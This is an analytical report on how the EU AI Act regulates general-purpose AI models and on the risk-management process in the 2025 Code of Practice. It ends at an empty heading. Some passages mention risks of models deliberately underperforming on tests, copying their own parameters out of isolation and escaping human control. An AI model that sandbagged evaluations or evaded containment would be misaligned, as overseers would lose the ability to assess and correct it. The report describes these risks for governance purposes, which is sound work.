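The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. In its impact assessment, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up at most 5 to 15 percent of AI applications, and the proposal put nearly all the duties on companies that built systems for those uses. It mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models only to say that they should cooperate with such companies "as appropriate". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of the negotiations, explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as those that classify images. The Commission assumed that a company building on one would get the information it needed from the supplier.

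Over the next two years, the Council and the Parliament each wrote their own rules for general-purpose AI. The final Act took elements from both, but its best-known instrument for these models, the Code of Practice, did not come from either version.

### The Council's plan to extend the high-risk duties

The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the first governments to handle the Act disagreed about general-purpose AI. Slovenia explicitly excluded it from the Act in late 2021. France drafted a new title in early 2022 that extended some of the high-risk duties to it. The Czech presidency kept the French approach, and the Council adopted it as its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so the plan was not a response to its success.

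Under this plan, the developer of a general-purpose system that could end up in a high-risk use would have had to meet some of the same requirements as the firm with the CV-screening tool. This would have kept everyone under one method and fitted the Council's view that the danger comes from how a system is used. But the plan did not settle how a developer could meet requirements that depend on an intended purpose. The member states increasingly disagreed about this, and they avoided a clash by leaving the question to a later implementing act, a set of detailed rules issued by the Commission. A developer could also have avoided the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

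### Parliament's article on foundation models

The Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 included an article on "foundation models", then a common term for models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The article would have required developers to identify and reduce their models' risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would have had to design their models not to produce illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

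Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, draw on Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, to explain the Parliament's reasoning. It wanted to cover the whole value chain so that developers would deal with problems such as bias early, whatever the model's final use. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to associate engineering with men. The developer can correct this once. If the law leaves the correction to customers, every company that builds on the model must discover the problem itself and may be unable to fix it without access to the training data.

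The Parliament's draft put its article on foundation models in the part of the Act on high-risk uses, which made the text inconsistent. The political groups also disagreed about the rules. The draft applied the same risk duties to all foundation models, so a start-up with a modest model would have had to do much the same work as OpenAI.

### The French, German and Italian objection

By the autumn of 2023, the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council favoured a tiered approach, with stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. The talks stalled on 10 November. According to Bareis (2023), Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models.

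The three governments proposed an alternative in a joint paper, reported by Reuters in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would write a model card, a document describing its model's abilities and limits, and a new public body could check these cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could introduce them later if companies broke the code.

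They argued mainly that the Act regulates applications of AI, and that the risks lie in those applications "rather than in the technology itself". They also opposed "un-tested norms". Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, added the economic argument that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Bareis also points to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading model developers in France and Germany.

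The argument about applications is orthodox product-safety thinking. It works well for the CV tool, which does no harm until an employer uses it to reject people, but less well when a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. No company has built an application for that purpose, and the model's developer is the only business that can prevent it. The complaint about untested norms was stronger, because nobody in 2023 had a reliable test for most of the risks that worried the Parliament, and a legal duty would not create one. But a compulsory code without penalties would have given a company little reason to hold back a profitable model.

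### The compromise of December 2023

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. It put legal duties on developers, as the Parliament wanted, but only developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce risks. The three governments had proposed codes of conduct in place of legal duties. The final Act includes a weaker version, codes of practice that developers can use to meet those duties.

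The negotiators took the tiered structure from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives all platforms basic duties and very large platforms additional ones. They took the right to contest a classification from the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant technology companies. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that they included this right because so little was known about the risks specific to such capable models.

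After the deal was reached, the member states' ambassadors considered reopening the negotiations before they approved the text, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. The Parliament then voted for it on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions.

Opinions differ on whether the separate rules fit the rest of the Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that they keep its risk-based approach and only add a category of risk that is not confined to any single use. That is true of the Act's general aim, but the legal trigger is different. The European Parliamentary Research Service says the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". In product-safety law, a powerful motor does not by itself make a machine subject to stricter rules, because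 the maker's intended use also matters.

### What Chapter V requires

Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act. For training data, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used, written on the AI Office's template.

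The CV firm benefits most from the second of these duties. If it builds its tool on another provider's model, it can now expect some of the information that the 2021 proposal left to cooperation. Its claim is weaker if the model is open-source. Providers that publish a model's parameters and let anyone use and change the model do not have to supply the first two kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

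Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The article does not set a minimum standard for meeting any of these duties.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
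|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Intended purpose, or a safety role in a regulated product | Capabilities, presumed above a set amount of training compute |
| Step before release | Conformity assessment, signed declaration and CE mark | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it |
| Outside assessor | Notified body in some cases | No notified body |
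| Supervisor | Mostly national authorities | AI Office |
| Source of technical detail | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice, until a standard exists |

General-purpose models don't need official approval before release, but neither do most high-risk systems before sale. The more important difference is that models don't need a conformity assessment. The CV firm has to finish its checks and sign a declaration before it can lawfully sell the tool, and customers can see whether the tool has a CE mark. A laboratory that released a model before completing its risk assessment would probably breach Article 55, but customers would have no missing mark or certificate to notice, because models don't require one.

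The negotiators met in private and left no public record of why they omitted this step. A likely reason is that general-purpose models fit conformity assessment so poorly that the negotiators could not have told a notified body what to test. Under the Council's 2022 plan, the Commission would have had to solve that problem in its implementing act.

Supervision also differs. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, while 27 countries share the work on high-risk systems. The European Union's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the AI Office's role to most systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. If a large model developer sold a CV-screening tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. If the small firm built the same tool on that model, a national authority would supervise the tool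 and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

As exceptions to this arrangement, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for systems provided by police forces and banks. If a system under the AI Office needs outside assessment, the Commission must assign it to a notified body. The AI Office will therefore be in charge of conformity assessments for some AI systems, but not for the general-purpose models it was set up to supervise.

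### Measuring risk by training compute

The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring it into the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication. For today's language models, a common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words it is trained on). The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four when training corrects the model's errors.

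Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations and put it in the stricter tier, although users might not notice any difference between the two models.

Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Researchers had suggested 10^26 in July 2023 as an example of where dangerous capabilities might begin, but the Act uses 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that nobody has made clear how "dangerous" capabilities relate to "high-impact" ones, or why the lower number is right.

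Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, but the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It may consider the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

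The European Commission describes systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", but the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations no longer singles those models out. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. In 2025, France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

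A higher threshold would spare providers of unremarkable models a good deal of work, but it would also miss more of the capable models that use little computation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the present threshold. No single threshold can exclude the mediocre models that use a lot of computation and include the capable ones that use little. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to designate more models individually, which takes staff and good tests.

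The Commission can change the Article 51 threshold on its own through a delegated act, which the Council or the Parliament can only block. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has the original threshold.

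### Small models and modified models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which gives developers little to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, therefore added a lower threshold. According to the Commission's summary, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language.

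This threshold is fairly low. A model with 7 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of training text takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, and a good laptop can run a model of that size. The threshold is only a guide, however, and a model that just transcribes speech would not be general enough to qualify, however much compute its developer used. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

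They also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the CV firm starts from a model with 100 billion parameters that was trained on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 operations. The threshold would then be 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the model further on 100 million tokens of job applications takes about 6 × 10^19, so the firm could use 33,000 times as much text before it reached the threshold.

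This suits the CV firm, which could hardly document the training of a model it did not build. The European Commission intends modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the danger. A small amount of further training, far below the one-third threshold, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. If the model is open, the original provider is then the only company with duties under Chapter V, and it may not know that the modified version exists.

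### What following the Code proves

The July 2025 Code of Practice has a narrower legal effect than many commentaries suggest. Under Article 53(4), which covers the duties of all providers, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Following a harmonised standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity. A provider that does neither must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Article 55(2) repeats this rule for systemic risk.

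Only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. A laboratory might follow everything the Code says about protecting its models from theft, and the AI Office might still consider the protection too weak. The laboratory could present its adherence as evidence, but the AI Office could find that evidence insufficient. If the laboratory had followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would bear the burden of proof.

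The European Commission calls codes of practice and harmonised standards similar tools, but adds that the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards". Summaries of the Act often blur this difference. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's table of the rules, says providers "ensure compliance" by following either codes or standards, as if the two had the same effect.

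The gap is smaller in practice than in law. The Commission has announced that, for companies that sign the Code, it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. These advantages might be enough to persuade a cautious company to sign, but they depend largely on the Commission's enforcement policy, which a future Commission could change, while the presumption is written into the Act.

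Articles 53 and 55 also require the code to be "approved", but the original Act was unclear about what that meant. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether a code was adequate. Separately, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, but a lawyer could still have argued that only an implementing act counted as approval.

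The amended Article 56, in force since July 2026, largely settles the question by dropping the implementing act. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The word "approved" remains in Articles 53 and 55, but it can now refer only to a favourable assessment. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity. Using that power might have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for providers that had refused to sign it.

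### The standard nobody has requested

The Act treats the Code as a stopgap, but the standards meant to replace it are a long way off. As of 21 October 2026, the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for any standard on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission wants to test the Code in practice first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, estimated that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

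That date is believable given how long the high-risk standards have taken. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the committee took as long as it did with EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in June 2030. It might cover only a small part of Chapter V.

Article 40 is a legal reason to move sooner, because it requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for the duties in Chapter V as well as those for high-risk systems. The Commission can answer that the requirement covers general-purpose models only "as applicable", which seems to leave it some choice about timing, though that answer will become less convincing every year.

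A standard would also separate drafting the rules from checking compliance, both of which the Commission now oversees. Its AI Office organised the drafting of the Code, the Commission judged the Code adequate, and the AI Office now decides whether companies have followed it. With a standard, outside committees would write the text and national bodies would vote on it, although the dispute over who sits on JTC 21 shows that this does not guarantee balance.

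The main argument for waiting is that a standard could be obsolete by the time it is published, because models outgrow their tests faster than a committee can standardise those tests. Bertuzzi adds that changes to the regulatory framework could also make a standard less relevant, and the Commission is revising the law on standardisation. JTC 21 also still has to complete most of its work on high-risk AI, which companies are waiting for.

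The presumption of conformity is a reason for caution about using standards for general-purpose models. A weak standard for hiring tools would protect some unfair products until it was revised. If a weak standard covered a model that can help someone attack a power grid, the AI Office would have to disprove the developer's compliance when it most needed a quick answer. The Code, by contrast, leaves the AI Office free to ask developers for more.

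These objections apply mainly to tests of dangerous capabilities, and less to the routine parts of Chapter V. The contents of incident reports, the layout of technical documentation and the methods for restricting access to stored models are unlikely to change with every new release. Under Article 40, even parts of a standard can carry the presumption of conformity, so the Commission could request standards on these routine matters first and leave model testing to the Code.

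A limited request would also give the Commission a fallback it now lacks. Under Article 41, it can write common specifications for general-purpose models only after it has asked the standards bodies and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate.

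## The risk-management process in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not give a method. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies one. The chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out ten commitments in 40 pages. Commitments 1 to 6 and 8 describe what a company that signs the Code does internally. The company writes a plan, finds and measures the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards and makes particular people responsible.

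### Nine authors and a thousand participants

The AI Office chose thirteen outside experts to write the Code, nine of them for this chapter. The chapter had three working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office looked for expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests.

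At JTC 21, by contrast, engineers from the companies that will have to follow a standard help write it. AI developers could comment on drafts of the Code and had their own workshops with the chairs, but they did not write it. The chairs also did not need consensus among participants or a vote of national standards bodies, which helps explain why they finished in nine months while EN 18286 took more than three years. They began in October 2024 and missed the Act's deadline by about ten weeks.

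An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft, in November 2024, drew 354 more, and the second, on 19 December, drew another 336. When the third draft came out on 11 March 2025, the European Commission put the number of participants at around 1,000 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

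The nine authors published a statement with the final text, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They cite "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and say they drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Much of the process would be heavy work for a company with one risk manager, though smaller companies get some relief, such as permission to write shorter reports.

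### What changed between the drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was preliminary and listed open questions under many of its measures. It described plans to add key performance indicators to show whether a company had carried out each measure. It also raised the possibility of if-then rules, under which a model with capability X would need safeguards Y, with indicators Z to guide them. One open question was which severity tiers to use and whether a standard for them was already emerging.

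By March 2025 the drafters had removed the indicators, and they warned readers not to expect any in the final text. The indicators were the part of the plan closest to a technical standard, in which a company can look up a figure, as a lift maker looks up the safety factor for ropes.

The number of safety commitments then fell from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final text, though most of the missing six moved into other commitments. Protection for employees who report risks weakened. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against them, while the final text mentions non-retaliation only as one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture.

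Participants argued most about which risks the Code should name. The first draft listed six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The digital-rights group CDT complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the March draft left discrimination and privacy out of its selected risks, although the Act's recitals mention both. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the draft made mandatory duties "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025).

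Pressure also came from the other direction. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports on a letter from the US Mission to the EU opposing the Code and a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last weeks of drafting.

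The privileged access, if it happened as described, was unfair to the other thousand participants. But outsiders cannot trace a particular deletion to a particular company, and the final text partly addresses the critics' concerns. It still does not list discrimination or privacy as a specified risk, but signatories now have to consider both when they look for further systemic risks. They may conclude that neither is systemic.

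### Two traditions in one Framework

The Code's commitments are in the same order as the steps in ISO 31000, which corporate risk managers would find familiar. Under that standard, an organisation sets its criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, compares the results with the criteria, treats unacceptable risks, and keeps monitoring. The Code, however, uses the Act's definition of risk.

Much of the content comes from AI laboratories. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies over the next eight months. People in the field call such rules if-then commitments. A company can decide on one while the danger is still hypothetical and no one is under pressure to meet a launch date.

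At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would publish policies of this kind, defining thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its policy whenever it liked. The Code is voluntary too, but a signatory has to show the AI Office what it has changed in its policy.

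Commitment 1 combines the two traditions in a document called the Framework. The laboratories' policies contributed the capability tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and a forecast of when the company expects a model to exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. Standards practice contributed the allocation of responsibilities, version numbers and regular reviews. METR (2025) has published a template that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of laboratories' policies.

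A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the signatory reviews the Framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if an incident or a new training method casts doubt on it. The review covers whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the signatory has followed it.

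The Framework also defines trigger points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company runs quick, often automated tests. Conformity assessment has no equivalent, but these tests are lighter than the full process, which is compulsory before release, and the company chooses the trigger points.

### How advanced is "state of the art"?

A signatory's Framework, tests, risk models and estimates must all be "state-of-the-art". In product law, this is a fairly modest requirement. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines the phrase as what experts generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. Article 8 of the AI Act similarly refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" for high-risk systems. For example, a lift maker who fits the brake that competent engineers normally use meets this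 requirement, even if a university has built a better one.

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Their glossary defines best practice as what providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. The Code's "best practice" is therefore close to what product law calls the state of the art, and the Code sets a higher standard than that.

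Suppose every laboratory tests cyber skills by giving a model one attempt at each task, and researchers then show that attackers can let it try ten times. If the model has a 10 percent chance on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The laboratories could keep their old test under the product-law meaning until the field had generally accepted the new one, but the Code would normally require them to switch to the new one unless a less advanced method could conclusively rule out the risk.

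The stricter meaning suits an industry of 5 to 15 providers. If accepted practice were enough, a handful of competitors could all keep using a weak test, and each could justify it by pointing to the others. The drawback is that methods at the forefront are sometimes wrong, and people have had less time to find their faults than they have with established techniques.

The Code's legal footing is also a little uncertain. Article 55 requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not define the phrase. If a court read the phrase as product lawyers do, the Code would demand more than the law, although the European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations. Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which appear in Article 8. This favours the chairs' position, since the legislators may have meant something different for the most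 capable models.

### Finding the risks

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to examine four specified risks. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for an amateur to obtain a weapon. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as one on a power grid. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

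None of the four risks depends on a model's intended purpose, so the company can start with a possible disaster and work back to its causes, as in a fishbone diagram. It writes scenarios for each risk and bases its tests on them.

The list closely resembles the one in OpenAI's first safety policy, of December 2023, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, but it stayed in the Code, so the Code does more than record what companies were already willing to do. Automated AI research, which had a separate entry in the Code's first draft, is now one of the capabilities from which other risks may arise.

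A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of possible risks under five headings from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and users that rely on the model. The signatory also considers factors such as how fast the harm would occur and whether anyone could reverse it.

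A provider can argue that discrimination fails the first test because it is not specific to advanced capabilities, since a small, old model can mark down women's job applications as well as a new one can. This is a reasonable reading of the Act's definition and probably the best defence of the shorter list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) adds a practical motive, which is that covering rights risks would have made costs harder for providers to calculate. It also observes that the specified risks barely refer to fundamental rights, except under harmful manipulation.

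However, the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and a provider's duty requires little if it can always find a reason to exclude risks to those rights. The high-risk rules will cover biased hiring tools from December 2027, but not a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly worse career advice because of their names. Whether this harm is specific to advanced capabilities may depend on whether people would have trusted a weaker chatbot for career advice.

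### Measuring them

Commitment 3 describes the analysis. The company first gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. It then tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. After release, the company keeps monitoring how people use the model.

The estimates of probability and severity, and the grid that combines them, are standard in risk management. Most of the tests come from the AI laboratories. In a human uplift study, for example, researchers compare how far people get with a dangerous task using the model and using only ordinary sources. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave. The Code also requires open-ended testing, because a company that tests only for the dangers on its list may miss an unexpected ability.

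Testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, a process called elicitation. Their skill should at least match that of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenarios. If a criminal group would connect the model to hacking tools and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, testing only the public version shows little about the risk from that group. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

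The rules for expressing the result are looser. A company may give a probability distribution or use a word such as "moderate" or "critical", presumably because a precise figure based on weak evidence would mislead people more. But the Code has no common scale, so two companies could mean quite different things by "moderate".

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ so much that the AI Office has difficulty comparing providers. It adds that evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and less on programmes that give trusted customers a version with different safeguards.

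### Tiers and safety margins

Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether the systemic risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable systemic risk tiers. These must be based on what a model can do, and may also include how the model tends to behave or how large the estimated risk is. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

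The company then compares the model with its risk tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as later improvements in the model's abilities, as well as for errors in the tests and for people getting around the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin or prescribe a formula for it.

In a hypothetical example, a company's Framework starts its cyber tier at 50 percent success on a set of expert hacking tasks. Below this level, the company releases models normally. At or above it, the Framework permits release only with close monitoring and customer identity checks, neither of which the company has built.

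The new model solves 38 percent of the tasks. The testers suspect that a skilled attacker could get it to solve more, so they add 10 percentage points for weak elicitation. They add another 8 because they expect better tools to improve its performance over the next six months. The total is 56 percent, so the company must treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

Measure 4.2 now applies, because the risk of such a model is not acceptable under the Framework without the missing safeguards. The company has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. If it builds the monitoring and limits the hacking functions to vetted security firms, it may then find the risk acceptable and release the model, even though the model is as capable as before.

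The outcome depended on the margin the company chose. With 5 points for elicitation and 6 for improvement, the total would have been 49, and the same model would have gone on sale without further safeguards. Chance is a third source of error. If the test had 100 independent tasks, chance could easily move a score of 38 by nine points in either direction. A careful company would also allow for this, or use more tasks.

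### Who should decide what is acceptable

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under this arrangement the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate. The claim about selecting risk categories is too strong for the Code, since a signatory cannot drop any of the four specified risks, but the rest is accurate. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient also has a commercial reason to look for arguments to raise it.

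These choices can change a model's score. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the company trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI counted each refused test task as a success, as though the model could have done it. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and refuses 20. Under OpenAI's method, it scores 50 percent and reaches the invented cyber tier, but a company that counted refusals as failures would record 30 percent.

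OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the Code did not require the company to present that choice as a judgement. The Code requires providers to give reasons for their acceptance criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate reason. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes a related complaint from the companies' side, that there is too little practical guidance on how to turn requirements such as measurable tiers into a working system.

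Defenders of the Code can point out that product-safety law also relies on the maker's judgement. For example, a firm with a CV-screening tool judges for itself the gap in the tool's results between men and women. But a standards committee, not the manufacturer, usually sets the safety factor for lift ropes, and outsiders can comment on its figure. The Code provides for no such committee, and so far nobody else has taken on that role.

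A better defence is that nobody could have written a sound figure into the Code in July 2025, because models were improving too fast for the tests to keep up and there was no record of accidents on which to base one. The developer has the best access to the model and can change a test as soon as it stops working.

Writing the criteria down also limits the company. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, praised the acceptance criteria in its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft because they make release decisions more transparent. An employee can point to the company's own rule when a manager wants to ignore it. The AI Office can also ask why a model that reached the tier went on sale without the promised safeguards.

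One weakness is that a company may change its acceptance criteria after the final tests. The third draft used the term "pre-defined" for these criteria, but the final text omits it. A company normally has its first Framework before the final tests, because the notification deadline usually falls during training. In the invented case, however, the company could update its Framework after seeing the score of 56 and raise the start of the cyber tier from 50 to 60 percent. It would have to record how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office, so it could hardly do this in secret. Still, a rule that froze the criteria before the final tests would place little burden on honest companies.

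Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the steps at which a provider has to make a value judgement. Every provider would record its decision at each step, and the AI Office could see which providers count refusals as successes. This would make lenient providers easier to find, though it would not by itself make them stricter.

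Letting companies set their own criteria was reasonable at first but becomes harder to defend over time. The AI Office now receives the Frameworks of all signatories and can compare their tiers. For cyber and biological risks, which companies have tested most, it could require every provider to report results on some common tasks, and later propose a minimum tier. These tasks would need frequent replacement. For loss of control, where people disagree even about what to measure, the companies' own criteria may have to remain in use for longer.

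### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Commitment 5 covers safeguards in and around the model, which must withstand attempts to break them, such as retraining the model or disguising a request. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving access to a few vetted users first. ISO 31000 calls this step risk treatment. The link between a risk tier and its safeguards is the laboratories' if-then commitment.

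The Code lists these examples in no order of preference, whereas product engineers put a safer design ahead of guards and warnings. The closest thing to a safer design is removing dangerous knowledge from training data. This may also remove knowledge that doctors need, and it helps little if the model can look the material up, so most developers depend on guards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends several independent layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. If a model fails to refuse one harmful request in ten and a filter also misses one in ten, both fail on only one in a hundred, provided that the failures are independent. If the same trick defeats both, the second layer adds no protection against it. The Code requires companies to test how well their safeguards withstand attack, which should reveal some of these shared weaknesses.

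Commitment 6 deals with the theft of a model's parameters, which are files. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the company's filters. The third draft required protection at level SL3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. The final text lets each company set its own Security Goal, which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary compares these outside attackers to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

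RAND describes its third level of attacker in nearly the same words, so the final text drops the label but keeps most of the substance. It is weaker at the upper end. The third draft named the higher levels, whereas the final text requires protection against a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects such an attacker. A company with one of the most capable models would have good reason to expect one.

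An appendix lists the security measures. Many are common in companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, such as multi-factor authentication, software updates and background checks. Others are specific to AI, including a register of every device that holds a copy of the parameters. The company must also treat its own models as possible insider threats and keep them in isolated environments so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere.

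A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is one of the places where the Code most resembles product-safety law. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Who answers for the risk inside the company

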